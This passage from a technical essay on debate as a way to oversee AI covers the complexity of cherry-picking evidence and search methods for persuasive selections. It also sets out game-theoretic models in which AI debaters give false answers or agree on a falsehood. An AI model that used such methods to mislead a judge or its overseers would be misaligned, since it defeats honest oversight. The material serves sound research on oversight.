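It is also as hard as anything in that class. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) is about explaining the outputs of neural networks, but an intermediate step in its proof is exactly the debater's problem. Given a formula, the true values of its variables, and a list of variables that one may reveal, the problem is to decide whether revealing the true values of some listed variables makes the formula true in more than half of the ways the other variables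 could turn out. The paper proves that this is NP^PP-hard. With the formula written as a network, the variables are the findings and the formula is the claim.

Wäldchen and colleagues start their proof from a problem in which one may choose the values of some variables freely. A debater can show only true values, so the proof adds a twin for each of these variables. The original's true value is 0 and the twin's is 1. The new claim has the same truth value as the old formula if every variable agrees with its twin. Otherwise its truth depends on a fair coin, so only the cases in which every variable agrees with its twin can move the verdict away from 1/2. In those cases, both variables in a pair are 0 if the debater shows only the original, and both are 1 if the debater shows only the twin. Choosing which true value to leave out therefore gives the debater the same control as choosing the values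 freely.

Two well-known results concern neighbouring problems:

| Source | What one chooses | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Grastien | Which true findings to show, given a list of all worlds | NP-complete |
| Wäldchen and colleagues | Which true findings to show, given a formula | NP^PP-hard |
| Krause and Guestrin | Which variables to observe before their values are known | NP^PP-complete |
| Park and Darwiche | The most probable values for a group of variables | NP^PP-complete |

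*Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) studies how to choose medical tests or sensors, before knowing their results, so that the observations are as useful as possible on average. This problem is NP^PP-complete even for polytrees, which are networks with no loops even if you ignore the direction of the arrows. The debater's problem is only in NP for polytrees, because computing a single verdict in them is easy.

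The contrast is sharper when the findings are independent given the claim, because a debater then only has to pick the findings that favor their side. For Krause and Guestrin's planner, even computing the expected usefulness of a set of tests can be as hard as the counting problems behind PP, because the planner has to average over all the results the tests might have. An honest inquirer planning an investigation can therefore face a harder computation than an advocate who already has the results.

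### What hardness does not protect against

A debater may still find a selection that wins when the best one is hard to compute, because NP-hardness concerns the worst case and a winning selection need not be the best. Wojtowicz himself mentions that cherry-picking is easy in some settings, for example when the findings are separate random measurements and the claim is about their average.

The hard cases in these proofs also depend on tiny differences between verdicts. In Grastien's construction, a debater who shows everything gets a verdict of 1/2, and the best selection beats that by less than 1/(4(1 + 2*n*)), which is about 0.004 with 30 elements. In the construction with twins, with 20 pairs, every possible verdict is within one part in two million of 1/2. It may be very hard to work out which side of 1/2 such a verdict falls on, but almost no real judge could tell the difference.

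Wäldchen and colleagues similarly note that if their problem only requires distinguishing a probability of 0.6 from one of 0.5, one can fill in the unknown variables at random and count how often the formula comes out true. About 220 random trials give the right answer at least two times in three, and repeating the procedure makes errors rarer. Their variables are independent coin flips, so the revealed ones are easy to fix at their true values. In other networks, the findings may be so improbable together that random trials almost never match them, and estimating the verdict remains difficult.

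A tight disclosure budget is a more serious obstacle, and it affects honest debaters too. The main problem in the same study is to find the fewest true values that make the formula's actual truth value sufficiently probable. In a debate, this amounts to convincing a judge of the truth with as few findings as possible. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an answer anywhere near the smallest possible number, even if small differences in probability do not matter. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2021) showed that the task becomes considerably easier for decision trees and some other classifiers if one accepts a set with no superfluous members instead of the smallest set.

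Wojtowicz wrote that the computation needed for persuasion can grow exponentially with the number of facts. This claim is stronger than what NP-hardness alone implies, which is that no polynomial-time method handles every case of persuasion unless P equals NP. A method that is slower than polynomial but faster than exponential could still exist, though it might not help much in practice. For example, a method that takes 2^√n steps would need 2¹⁰⁰ steps for 10,000 findings.

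Hardness is a greater problem for someone certifying a judge than for a debater, because the certifier has to show that no subset crosses the threshold, while the debater only has to find one that does.

### Searching from inside and bounding from outside

The simplest method is greedy search, which starts with no findings and repeatedly adds whichever one moves the verdict furthest in the desired direction. It stops when the budget runs out or no single addition helps. Greedy search gives the best selection when the findings are independent, but it can fail when two findings matter only together.

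Suppose, with invented numbers, that a letter has a prior probability of 1/2 of being a forgery, which is the claim under debate. Half of forged letters and half of genuine letters are dated before 1950. A certain ink appears in 5% of genuine letters dated before 1950, 95% of genuine letters dated later, and 50% of forged letters whatever their date. The letter is dated 1940 and written in this ink. Its seller has a record of selling forgeries, which has a likelihood ratio of 3 and is independent of the other two findings.

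The date alone has a likelihood ratio of 1. So does the ink, since it appears in half of all genuine letters and half of all forgeries. Greedy search therefore selects only the seller's record and stops at a verdict of 0.75. But the date and the ink together have a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.05 = 10, which gives a verdict of 0.909, and all three findings give 0.968.

One remedy is local search, which also tries removing findings or swapping one for another. With a budget of two, it could start from the seller's record and the date, then swap the record for the ink, moving the verdict from 0.75 to 0.909. Park and Darwiche used local search to look for the most probable values of a group of variables and found accurate answers in many of their test networks. Greedy search often does well too. Krause and Guestrin compared it with an optimal method that works for variables arranged in a chain.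 When they chose which hours of the day to read a temperature sensor, the optimal method reduced uncertainty by several percent more with fewer than about half of the readings, and the two methods chose almost the same hours with many readings. In a DNA task with six observations, however, the optimal method made 25% fewer classification errors.

A debater could produce any verdict that these searches find, but a more extreme one may exist, so the searches can't give a safe limit on how far the verdict can move. One can get such a limit from the largest weight each finding could ever carry.

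To compute this weight, look at the finding's table in the network. Take the highest probability the table gives the finding in any row where the claim is true, and divide it by the lowest probability in any row where the claim is false. If the claim is not one of the finding's parents, use all the rows for both. The logarithm of this ratio is the finding's maximum weight. Then, for every subset a debater might show,

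log-odds after the hearing ≤ prior log-odds + the sum of all the positive maximum weights

This holds as long as no path of arrows leads from a finding to the claim. The order in which an ideal judge hears the findings does not affect the verdict, so we can assume the judge hears causes before their effects. The probability the judge gives to each new finding is then a weighted average of entries in its table, and the ratio of two such averages cannot exceed the ratio of the highest entry to the lowest. With a budget of *k* findings, the limit includes only the *k* largest positive weights. Swapping "highest" and "lowest" gives a limit at the bottom of the range.

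For the letter, the maximum likelihood ratios are 1 for the date, 10 for the ink and 3 for the seller's record. The upper limit on the odds is 30, which is a verdict of 0.968, and a debater who shows all three findings reaches it. With a budget of two, the limit is still 0.968, but the best available verdict is 0.909. The gap can be much wider. In the burglary example, the limit is 0.93 and the highest verdict is 0.557, because the limit counts each neighbour's call at full weight even though both calls depend on the same alarm. Treating the two calls as a single finding that cannot weigh more than the alarm lowers the limit to 0.583. A table that contains a zero may give no limit.

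Branch and bound combines the two approaches. It decides on one finding at a time, parents before children, and splits the search into one branch that shows the finding and one that leaves it out. In each branch, it computes the odds so far and multiplies them by the largest factor by which the undecided findings could raise them. If the result is no higher than the best odds already found, it abandons the branch. Suppose the best selection so far gives odds of 10. A branch with odds of 1/4, whose undecided findings can multiply the odds by at most 32, cannot get above 8, so the search abandons it. If 20 findings are still undecided, this eliminates more than a million subsets.

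In bad cases branch and bound still has to visit most of the subsets, but it gives a usable result even if stopped early. The verdict from the best selection found so far is a lower limit on the highest possible verdict, and the highest limit among the branches still open is an upper limit. If both limits fall on the same side of the judge's threshold, the highest possible verdict does too, and a longer search would not change that. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) explains another approach, which solves NP^PP problems on Bayesian networks by translating them into logic problems.

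### NAG, a program that looked for arguments

*Bayesian Reasoning in an Abductive Mechanism for Argument Generation and Analysis* (Zukerman, McConachy and Korb, 1998) describes NAG (Nice Argument Generator), a program that searched over whole arguments in this way. A "nice" argument was both persuasive to its audience and sound. NAG tested persuasiveness with a Bayesian network representing what the audience believed, and soundness with another, the normative model, representing what the evidence supported. The user gave NAG a proposition to argue for and a target range of probabilities for each network. The target did not have to be high, since a range such as 0.5 to 0.6 could be used to raise doubts about something the audience believed too strongly.

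NAG searched only part of the networks. It started from the ideas in the conversation so far, spread "activation" from them to related ideas, as in psychological models of attention, and kept only the propositions that became active enough. It then looked for more information about those propositions, computed the effect of the resulting argument in both networks, and repeated the cycle until the argument reached both targets or NAG could go no further. Finally, it removed propositions one at a time for as long as the argument still reached both targets.

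In one example, NAG had to argue that a large asteroid struck the Earth about 65 million years ago. The first cycle produced only one usable premise, the widespread deposits of iridium from that time. The second connected the extinction of the dinosaurs and the spread of giant sequoias to a sudden cooling of the climate, and so to the asteroid. With these added, the argument reached its targets. NAG then cut the giant crater in the Gulf of Mexico, which supported the claim but wasn't needed to reach them.

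Zukerman and colleagues tested this argument on 32 people over the web. Among those who had no opinion or a wrong one, 58% came to believe in the asteroid strike, but the sample was too small for this shift to be statistically significant. The shortcut based on attention worked well in five sample scenarios. In the largest, which used a 120-node Bayesian network, it cut the average time from 131 seconds to 33. Across all five, NAG produced the same arguments with and without the shortcut in every run but one.

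Without its normative target, NAG would search for persuasive selections whether or not they were sound. Even with that target, its check was weaker than a comparison with the full-evidence verdict. To save time, NAG computed an argument's soundness using only the part of the normative model in focus, so a finding outside that part had no effect, even if it would have undermined the argument.

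## Computing the verdict when two debaters choose against each other

The reachable ranges so far assume that one debater chooses everything the judge sees. An opponent can narrow them a lot. In the burglary example, where both neighbours called and there was an earthquake, a single debater could move the verdict as low as 0.010 or as high as 0.557. Suppose instead that two debaters take turns, one arguing for a burglary and one against, and each shows one finding or something irrelevant. The debater arguing for a burglary can do no better than Mary's call, and the opponent can do no better than the earthquake. The verdict is then 0.031 whoever starts, close to the full-evidence verdict of 0.032.

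How much an opponent helps depends on the question and the number of turns. Kovařík and Carey worked this out for a deliberately simple kind of debate.

### Feature debate

In a "feature debate", a world is an endless list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. Every feature is a finding that a debater may show. The question asks for the value of some function of the features, which is also between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no claim, the function is 1 in worlds where the claim is true and 0 in the others. The debate goes like this:

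1. Both debaters see the whole world. The judge knows only how probable each world is.
2. The debaters choose their answers at the same time.
3. A coin toss decides who starts. They take turns showing one finding each, without repeats, until each has had *N* turns.
4. The judge's verdict is the average value of the function over all worlds that match the findings shown, weighted by their probabilities. This judge applies Bayes' rule correctly but has selection neglect.
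5. Each debater's payoff is the opponent's distance from the verdict minus their own.

The debater with the higher answer therefore wants the highest possible verdict, and the other wants the lowest. To find out where they end up, one works backwards. For every situation that could exist before the last turn, find the last speaker's best finding. Then find the best finding for the turn before that, given how the last speaker will respond, and so on back to the start. This produces two numbers:

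- The *max-min verdict* is the result when the debater who wants a high verdict starts and the one who wants a low verdict speaks last.
- The *min-max verdict* is the result when they speak in the opposite order.

The max-min verdict is never higher than the min-max verdict, since speaking last cannot hurt.

The two differ in the following invented case. Two switches control a lamp, and the lamp is on if exactly one of them is up. The judge thinks each switch has a 0.1 probability of being up, independently of the other. In fact both are up and the lamp is off. The debate is over the claim that the lamp is on, and the judge initially gives this claim a probability of 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Showing the judge one switch raises the verdict to 0.9, and showing both lowers it to 0. Each debater has one turn.

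If the debater who wants a low verdict speaks last, the other won't show a switch, because the opponent would then show the second one and bring the verdict to 0. Both show something irrelevant instead, and the verdict stays at 0.18, which is the max-min verdict. If the debater who wants a high verdict speaks last, one switch will be showing at the end whatever the opponent does, so the min-max verdict is 0.9. The right answer is 0.

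Working backwards takes a lot of computation when there are many findings. With 40 findings and three turns each, the debaters could produce about 2.8 billion different sequences. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) proves that a computer can find the error of any given rule for choosing the winner in time polynomial in the size of the fully written-out game, but that size may be enormous.

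### Which answers the debaters give

The debaters can foresee all this when they choose their answers. Averaged over the coin toss, a debater's payoff is the opponent's distance from the interval between the two verdicts, minus the debater's own distance from it. The optimal answers are therefore exactly those inside the interval. Kovařík and Carey's appendix gives half this payoff, which doesn't change the result.

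In the lamp example, suppose one debater gives the true answer, 0, and the other answers 0.5. If the debater who answered 0.5 speaks last, the verdict is 0.9, and that debater's payoff is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. If the truthful debater speaks last, the verdict is 0.18, and the other debater's payoff is 0.18 − 0.32 = −0.14. Averaged over the two speaking orders, the debater who answered 0.5 gains 0.18 and the truthful one loses 0.18. Training on this payoff would teach debaters not to give the true answer.

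Optimal debaters may give any answer between the two verdicts, so the worst error is the distance from the true value to the farther verdict. For the lamp, this distance is 0.9.

More turns can fix this. If the function depends on no more than *N* features, either debater can show all of them alone. With two turns each, for example, either debater could show both switches. Once the judge has seen every relevant feature, only one value is possible, whatever else is shown. The debater who wants a high verdict can therefore keep it from ending below the true value, and the opponent can keep it from ending above. Both ends of the interval then equal the true value, and giving the right answer is the only optimal choice.

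The guarantee fails if the debaters are even one turn short. For functions that depend on *N* + 1 features, Kovařík and Carey constructed one question on which the error in the worst world is 1, the maximum, and another on which the average error over all worlds is 1/2.

### Three kinds of hard question

The worst-case example is a conjunction, a claim that is true only if every one of several things is true. Suppose the claim is that all ten seals on a shipment are intact, which is true, but the judge gives each seal an independent 1/2 chance of being broken. The debater defending the claim has to show all ten seals, while the opponent only has to avoid showing any. With nine turns each, the judge ends with a probability of 1/2 that the claim is true. With five turns each, that probability is 1/32. The question favours the opponent from the start, because if one seal were broken, the opponent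 could disprove the claim in a single turn by showing it.

The size of the error depends on the judge's expectations. If the judge thought each seal had only a 0.1 probability of being intact, the verdict after nine seals would be 0.1. Kovařík and Carey get an error of 1 by requiring each feature to have one exact value out of a continuous range. The judge gives that value zero probability in advance, so the verdict stays at 0 until the last feature appears.

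An exclusive-or of many features is true if an odd number of them are 1. The lamp is a case with two features. If the judge thinks every feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, learning nine out of ten doesn't help, because the tenth is equally likely to reverse the result or leave it unchanged. The verdict stays at 1/2 unless every feature is revealed, and either debater can prevent that if the opponent has too few turns to reveal them all alone. The true value is 0 or 1, so a verdict of 1/2 is always off by 1/2. The judge started at 1/2 and learned nothing, so this error is arguably harmless if the judge realises that the debate was uninformative, but not if the judge goes on to act as though it had settled something.

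The version with skewed expectations is worse. If the judge thinks each of many switches is very unlikely to be up, but all of them are up, each switch a debater shows swings the verdict from nearly 0 to nearly 1 or back, so whoever speaks last wins. Such worlds are rare if the judge's expectations are accurate (both switches are up in only 1% of worlds in the lamp example), but a judge with wrong expectations could encounter them often.

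The remaining kind of hard question involves stalling. Kovařík and Carey take any function and multiply it by a factor that equals 0 when a feature *x* has one particular value and a second feature *y* does not, and 1 otherwise. The judge considers the 0 case so improbable that it doesn't affect the verdict until a debater shows *x*. The verdict then drops to 0, and the other debater has to use a turn to show that *y* makes the factor 1.

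An objection can take several findings to answer. If each took only one, objections might not matter much. Suppose the honest debater has eight turns and needs five findings to prove a claim. If the opponent uses two turns to raise two objections that each take two findings to answer, the honest debater needs nine findings, one more than the turns allow. This differs from the flooding that Hahn and colleagues simulated, in which irrelevant items slowed everyone down. When each debater has a fixed number of turns, an irrelevant finding wastes only the turn of the debater who shows it.

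### Independent findings, round by round

These difficulties don't arise when the findings are independent given the claim, because each finding then adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, regardless of what else has been shown. Neither debater gains by waiting, blocking or anticipating a reply, so each shows the strongest findings on their own side, and the order of speaking makes no difference. The max-min and min-max verdicts are equal, so the interval shrinks to a single verdict, which can still be wrong.

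In the six-finding example, the full-evidence verdict is 1/3:

| Rounds | Findings shown | Odds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F1 and G1 | 8 × 1/4 = 2 | 2/3 |
| 2 | also F2 and G2 | 2 × 2 × 1/4 = 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | also F3 and G3 | 1 × 2 × 1/4 = 1/2 | 1/3 |

A judge who accepts claims above 1/2 would accept this one after one round, be undecided after two, and correctly reject it after three. In the earlier calculation, a single debater showing one finding could have produced a verdict anywhere from 0.20 to 0.889. Adding an opponent takes away that choice, but the judge still reaches the wrong verdict after one round.

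The error comes from what neither side had time to show:

full-evidence log-odds = log-odds after the debate + unshown support − unshown opposition

After one round, the log-odds are +1. The unshown support is F2 and F3, worth 2 in total, and the unshown opposition is G2 and G3, worth 4. Including them gives 1 + 2 − 4 = −1, the log-odds on all the evidence. A short debate therefore favours the side whose evidence is concentrated in one or two strong findings over the side with many moderate ones, even if the moderate ones weigh more in total.

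The six findings show that when a fixed number of turns cuts off both sides, a judge who treats the evidence as a random sample may not reach the verdict they would have reached with full information. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) describes a result from the economics of litigation in which a jury that treats the evidence this way does reach its full-information verdict, provided both litigants produce evidence. In that model, however, litigants pay for the evidence they produce.

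The judge can at least estimate how far the unshown findings could move the verdict. If both debaters show their strongest findings first, no unshown finding can be stronger than the last one shown for the same side. After two rounds, the latest finding for the claim is F2, worth +1, and the latest against it is G2, worth −2. If the judge knows that there are six findings in total, two are left. At the extremes, both support the claim and add 2 to the log-odds, or both oppose it and subtract 4. The odds are currently 1, so the full-evidence odds must lie between 1/16 and 4, and the verdict between 0.06 and 0.80. Kovařík and Carey's own formula uses the stronger of the two latest findings in both directions and gives a looser range of 1/16 to 16. After only one round, even the tighter calculation barely narrows the range, since it puts the log-odds somewhere between −7 and +13.

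The same reasoning shows when a debate can safely end early. Suppose the log-odds are +5, three rounds remain, and the losing side's latest finding was worth −1. Three more findings can lower the log-odds only to +2, so a judge with a threshold of 1/2 can stop now and reach the same decision.

Both calculations depend on the debaters showing their strongest findings first, and would be wrong if a debater saved the best one for last. Debaters have no reason to start with their strongest findings when the number of rounds is fixed, because the total is the same in any order. They do have a reason if the hearing can stop early, since it might end before their best finding came out.

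Another favourable case is when the importance of the features falls off in a known way. Suppose the first feature can change the answer by at most 1/2, the second by at most 1/4, the third by at most 1/8, and so on, and each turn reveals one more binary digit of some feature. Either debater can then narrow down the answer alone by spending most of their turns on the important features. According to the calculation in Kovařík and Carey's appendix, the error after *n*(*n* + 1)/2 turns each is at most (*n* + 2)/2^(*n* + 1). This bound is about 0.19 after ten turns and 0.006 after 55, even though the answer depends on infinitely many features.

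### Swapping the speaking order

A judge rarely knows the true value, so Kovařík and Carey propose a check that does not require it. They suggest holding the debate twice and reversing the speaking order the second time. If the result changes a lot, the debate is probably far from the truth.

This is because the two orders produce the two ends of the interval. The true value cannot be close to both ends of a wide interval, so the worst error is at least half the interval's width. For the lamp, the two orders give 0.18 and 0.9, a gap of 0.72. The worst error must therefore be at least 0.36, and it is actually 0.9.

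The check works in one direction only. A small gap says nothing about accuracy:

| Debate | Gap between the two orders | Actual error |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp, one turn each | 0.72 | up to 0.9 |
| Ten intact seals, five turns each | 0 | 0.97 |
| Exclusive-or with even expectations, too few turns | 0 | 0.5 |
| Six independent findings, one round | 0 | 0.33 |

In the last three cases, neither debater can gain by speaking last, so a designer who relied on this check alone would have approved all three debates.

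Real judges can also respond to speaking order for reasons unrelated to which findings are available. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four language models debated 145 moral and opinion questions, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. In the version where the second speaker could read and answer the first speaker's latest argument, the second speaker won far more than half of the 290 debates in five of the six model pairings, even though the first speaker had picked which side to argue. The questions had no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show whether the advantage led to more errors.

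Human judges seemed to lean the other way in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026). Each of the 369 participants read one debate between language models about who was guilty in a detective story. They chose the real culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as a preference for the first speaker. But they used only four stories and kept the same speaking order for each, so they were comparing one pair of stories with another, and accuracy varied widely from story to story. Testing for an effect of speaking order requires debating the same case in both orders.

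### When the number of debaters matters

Kovařík and Carey fix the number of debaters at two. Sornwanee (2026) allows any number in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* and finds that the outcome can depend on whether the number is odd or even.

In this model, all the debaters know the right answer. They announce their answers in turn, each having heard the earlier ones. If they all agree, the judge must accept their answer without a debate. Otherwise, each debater presents one piece of evidence per round for their own answer. For each piece, the judge, who has selection neglect, adds one unit to that answer's score on a logarithmic scale, or 1 + λ units if the answer is true, so λ measures how much easier the truth is to support. At the end, the judge chooses the answer with the highest probability. The debaters who gave it share one unit of reward, and every debater also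 receives ε if the judge is right. If ε is negative, the debaters slightly prefer the judge to be wrong.

Sornwanee considers the case of two possible answers, small λ and ε, and enough rounds for λ to outweigh the judge's initial opinion. If λ is positive and ε is negative, all the debaters tell the truth when their number is even and give the false answer when it is odd.

With two debaters, a disagreement leaves each answer with one supporter, and λ makes the true answer win. The second debater therefore always gives the true answer, and the first can win a share of the reward only by doing the same. With three debaters, the answer with two supporters wins, because a small λ cannot outweigh an extra supporter. If the first two disagree, the third can make either answer win and would get half the reward either way, so the third picks the false answer because of ε. The second debater can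 anticipate this. If the first answer is true, agreeing with it means splitting the reward three ways, while giving the false answer leads the third debater to do the same and splits the reward two ways. The first debater would then get no share for giving the true answer, and so gives the false answer too.

The odd and even cases differ only because λ and ε pull in opposite directions. Working through the other combinations in the same way gives a fuller picture:

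| | Truth easier to support (λ > 0) | Falsehood easier to support (λ < 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters prefer a correct judge (ε > 0) | Truth for any number | Truth if odd, falsehood if even |
| Debaters prefer a mistaken judge (ε < 0) | Truth if even, falsehood if odd | Falsehood for any number |

The order of the answers matters too. If three or four debaters had to answer simultaneously, as in feature debate, "everyone tells the truth" and "everyone gives the false answer" would both be stable, because a single debater who switched would be in a losing minority. The result stays the same only with two debaters. Adding a third possible answer, however, does not change the outcome for three debaters, who still all give a false one.

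The larger group wins mainly because the model assumes that evidence never runs out. Each additional debater brings more evidence, and a judge with selection neglect counts all of it as new. If the debaters instead drew on one finite set of findings and had time to show all of them, the number of speakers on each side would not matter. If the full set favoured the truth, the true answer would win whenever anyone gave it, and with a small ε every debater would give it, whether the number of debaters was odd or even. Giving each answer the same total speaking time would have a similar effect when λ is positive.

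The rewards also have to depend mostly on winning. With two debaters, a positive λ and an ε below −1/2, the second debater would rather join a false answer than win alone with the true one, so both give the false answer. The hearing may have to be long too. If the judge starts 90% sure of the false answer and λ is 0.1, two debaters need at least 22 rounds before the true answer can win a disagreement.

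For the usual debate between two systems, the model's prediction depends on whether the truth is easier to support than the falsehood, which is close to Irving and colleagues' original assumption. In every equilibrium above, the debaters agree from the start, so the judge sees no evidence and cannot tell a true consensus from a false one.

### How little the judge has to read

Debaters in these models can show evidence, but they cannot make claims about what several findings add up to. Irving and colleagues' proposal allowed such claims, which make some of the hard questions easy. A debater who says that at least one of the ten seals is broken can be required to say which half of them contains a broken one, and then to keep halving the group in the same way. After at most four choices, one seal is left for the judge to inspect.

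Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how few bits a judge has to read in debates of this kind. Their main technique is cross-examination. One debater writes out an entire computation, step by step. The opponent either accepts it or points to one step that does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads which step it is, the claimed result of that step and its two inputs, and checks only that. If the computation consists of *m* elementary logical operations, naming the step takes log₂ *m* bits and checking it takes three more, so

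bits read ≤ log₂ *m* + 3

Computing the exclusive-or of a million features takes just under a million operations, each combining two bits, so the judge can settle the question by reading 23 bits. In a feature debate, either side could leave the question unsettled by withholding a single feature.

Cross-examination also makes it harder to leave findings out. In the six-finding example, one debater could write down the running total of the log-odds after each finding (3, 4, 5, 3, 1, −1). Skipping G1 would leave the fourth total at 5 instead of 3. The opponent would point to that total, and the judge would check it against the previous total and G1. The judge would then reach the full-evidence verdict after looking at only one finding. This works only if both debaters and the judge agree on the likelihood ratios and accept the list of six findings as complete, because the check can't detect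 a finding that was never listed.

The judge cannot manage with many fewer readings. If the right answer depends on every one of *n* input bits, the judge must be able to read any of them, depending on what the debaters say. Across all possible debates, a judge who makes 19 yes-or-no readings can reach at most 524,287 different positions, which is too few for a million bits. The minimum is therefore log₂ *n*, or about 20 readings for a million bits. Letting the judge choose what to read at random and be wrong a third of the time lowers this minimum by at most three readings.

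Brown-Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is that the problems a debate can settle with a number of readings proportional to log *n* are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and some fixed help for each input length *n*. It even includes finding the most misleading selection of findings in a Bayesian network. The factor in front of log *n* depends on the problem, so their statement that a million bits require "only around 20 queries", however complex the problem, is somewhat too strong. A computation with *n*² operations would require 43, which is still very little reading. Raising the lower limit on readings would be difficult. Proving that some problem in NP needs at least log₂ *n* + 6 readings would also prove that it takes at least 8*n* logical operations, and the best limit of that kind proved so far is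 about 5*n*.

These theorems assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who can spot any mistake in a computation. Real debaters may produce a long argument that contains a flaw nobody can find in a reasonable time. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol for debaters with limited computing power. One debater breaks a claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true. The opponent can pick a sub-claim to pursue in the same way, or win by showing that the breakdown is too sensitive, meaning that a few errors in the sub-claims would overturn the original claim.

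Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and a debater says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so the debater has misdescribed at least 17 of the 66. An opponent who doesn't know which ones can pick one of the 66 at random and will find a misdescribed paper at least a quarter of the time. If the debater had said that 50 papers support the claim, it could be false with only one paper misdescribed, and a random pick would then find that paper one time in 50.

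Li and colleagues measure this with a number ρ, which is about 4 for the claim about 66 papers and 50 for the claim about 50 papers. If each sub-claim must be broken down again, to a depth of *d* levels, the opponent has a probability of at least 1/ρ^*d* of reaching a false statement that the judge can check. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that probability is 1/64, and about 190 repetitions would catch the error 95% of the time. Checking every statement would mean checking 99³, or nearly a million.

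They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgments only by asking for them one at a time, because the number of judgments must grow at least in proportion to ρ^*d*. This makes two of the hard questions from feature debate difficult here too. In a conjunction of 99 sub-claims that a debater says are all true, or an exclusive-or of 99 sub-claims, any single error reverses the answer, so ρ is 99. An opponent who knows where the error is can still point straight to it, but one who has to search has a 1 in 99 chance of picking it at each level.

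## Working out what a suspicious judge should conclude

Most of the verdicts so far come from a judge who takes every finding at face value. A selection-aware judge applies Bayes' rule too, but to a different event. "Flips 4, 6 and 9 came up heads" is one event. "A speaker who picks flips in this way reported that flips 4, 6 and 9 came up heads" is another, and it is the one the judge has observed. The likelihood ratio that matters is therefore

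likelihood ratio of a report = P(the speaker gives this report | claim true) / P(the speaker gives this report | claim false)

In the earlier example of ten coin flips, three reported heads gave a probability of 8/9 for the heads-heavy coin if the reporter had picked the flips in advance, and 1/17 if the reporter had named every head. A third kind of reporter may name only three flips, and names three heads whenever there are at least three. The heads-heavy coin produces at least three heads in ten flips 99.7% of the time, and the tails-heavy coin does so 70% of the time. The reporter could therefore usually find three heads with either coin, so the true report has a likelihood ratio of only 1.42, and the probability of the heads-heavy coin is 0.587.

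It also matters whether the speaker has finished. Suppose a reporter names heads one at a time, in no particular order, until there are none left:

| Heads named | Taken at face value | Reporter may go on | Reporter has finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.889 | 0.587 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.970 | 0.812 | 0.500 |
| 7 | 0.992 | 0.966 | 0.941 |

Once the reports stop at five heads, the judge is back at 1/2, because the other five flips must have been tails. Yudkowsky described this pattern in a reply to a reader of his essay on filtered evidence, in which belief rises with each point the clever arguer makes, then drops when the arguer stops. Another reader added that a weak opening already counts against the arguer's side, since people usually lead with their best points.

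The Monty Hall puzzle, which Yudkowsky uses in the essay, has the same structure. A prize is behind one of three doors, and a contestant picks door 1. The host opens door 2, and the room behind it is empty. If the host always opens an empty room that the contestant didn't pick, choosing at random when there are two, the prize is behind door 3 with probability 2/3. If he always opens door 2, whatever is behind it, the probability is 1/2. If he opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the prize, the probability is 0.

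A judge has reason to be suspicious only about the findings they have not seen. A judge who already knows every finding learns nothing from which ones a speaker presents. Yudkowsky also warns against using "that argument was filtered" to dismiss unwelcome facts.

### Unravelling

When the reporter names every head, the judge learns how many tails there were, even though the reporter never mentions one. Economists call the general version of this effect unravelling. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses it for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He may hide any of them and be as vague as he likes, but he cannot state anything false. The buyer orders more when he expects higher quality, and a larger order earns the salesman a larger commission.

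Suppose a debater who wants a high verdict has a laboratory result that, if shown, would put the verdict at 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 or 0.1, all equally likely. If the judge learned nothing from silence, the verdict would stay at 0.5 when the debater showed nothing, so a debater with a result worth 0.9 or 0.7 would show it. Silence would then mean the result was worth 0.5, 0.3 or 0.1, and the judge should put the verdict at their average, 0.3. A debater with 0.5 would now do better by showing it, which lowers the average for silence to 0.2. A debater with 0.3 would then show it too, so silence can only mean 0.1.

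Milgrom proved, without relying on the step-by-step story, that this happens in every equilibrium of his model in which the buyer responds sensibly to whatever the salesman reports. The salesman can always show everything, so whatever the data, the report he prefers must leave the buyer expecting at least as much quality as the full data would. But a buyer who draws correct conclusions is right on average, so the buyer can expect too much in some cases only by expecting too little in others. Since the buyer never expects too little, the buyer never expects too much either. Milgrom notes that Sanford Grossman had given essentially the same argument in 1980.

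For this to work, the judge must know what evidence exists, that the debater holds it, and which verdict the debater wants. Milgrom concedes that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". The debater must also be able to show any finding without expense or effort.

A disclosure budget weakens the result. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only *k* of the *N* pieces of data, when the pieces are independent given the quality and of the same kind. In one equilibrium, the salesman shows the *k* most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that none of the others is better than the worst of these. The reporter who may name three flips is an example. The suspicious judge who arrives at 0.587 has drawn the right conclusion from the report, and the verdict is no longer biased. But the judge can't recover the missing flips, so the verdict is the same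 whether the coin came up heads three times or nine.

### When the debater may have nothing to show

A debater may be silent simply because they have nothing to report. Ronald Dye included this possibility in a 1985 model of company announcements. In the model's simplest form, the claim has a prior probability of 1/2, and the debater has a test result with probability 0.6, whether or not the claim is true. The result is favourable with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. The debater shows favourable results and hides unfavourable ones.

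If the debater shows a favourable result, the verdict is 0.8. Silence has these probabilities:

P(silence | claim true) = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52

P(silence | claim false) = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88

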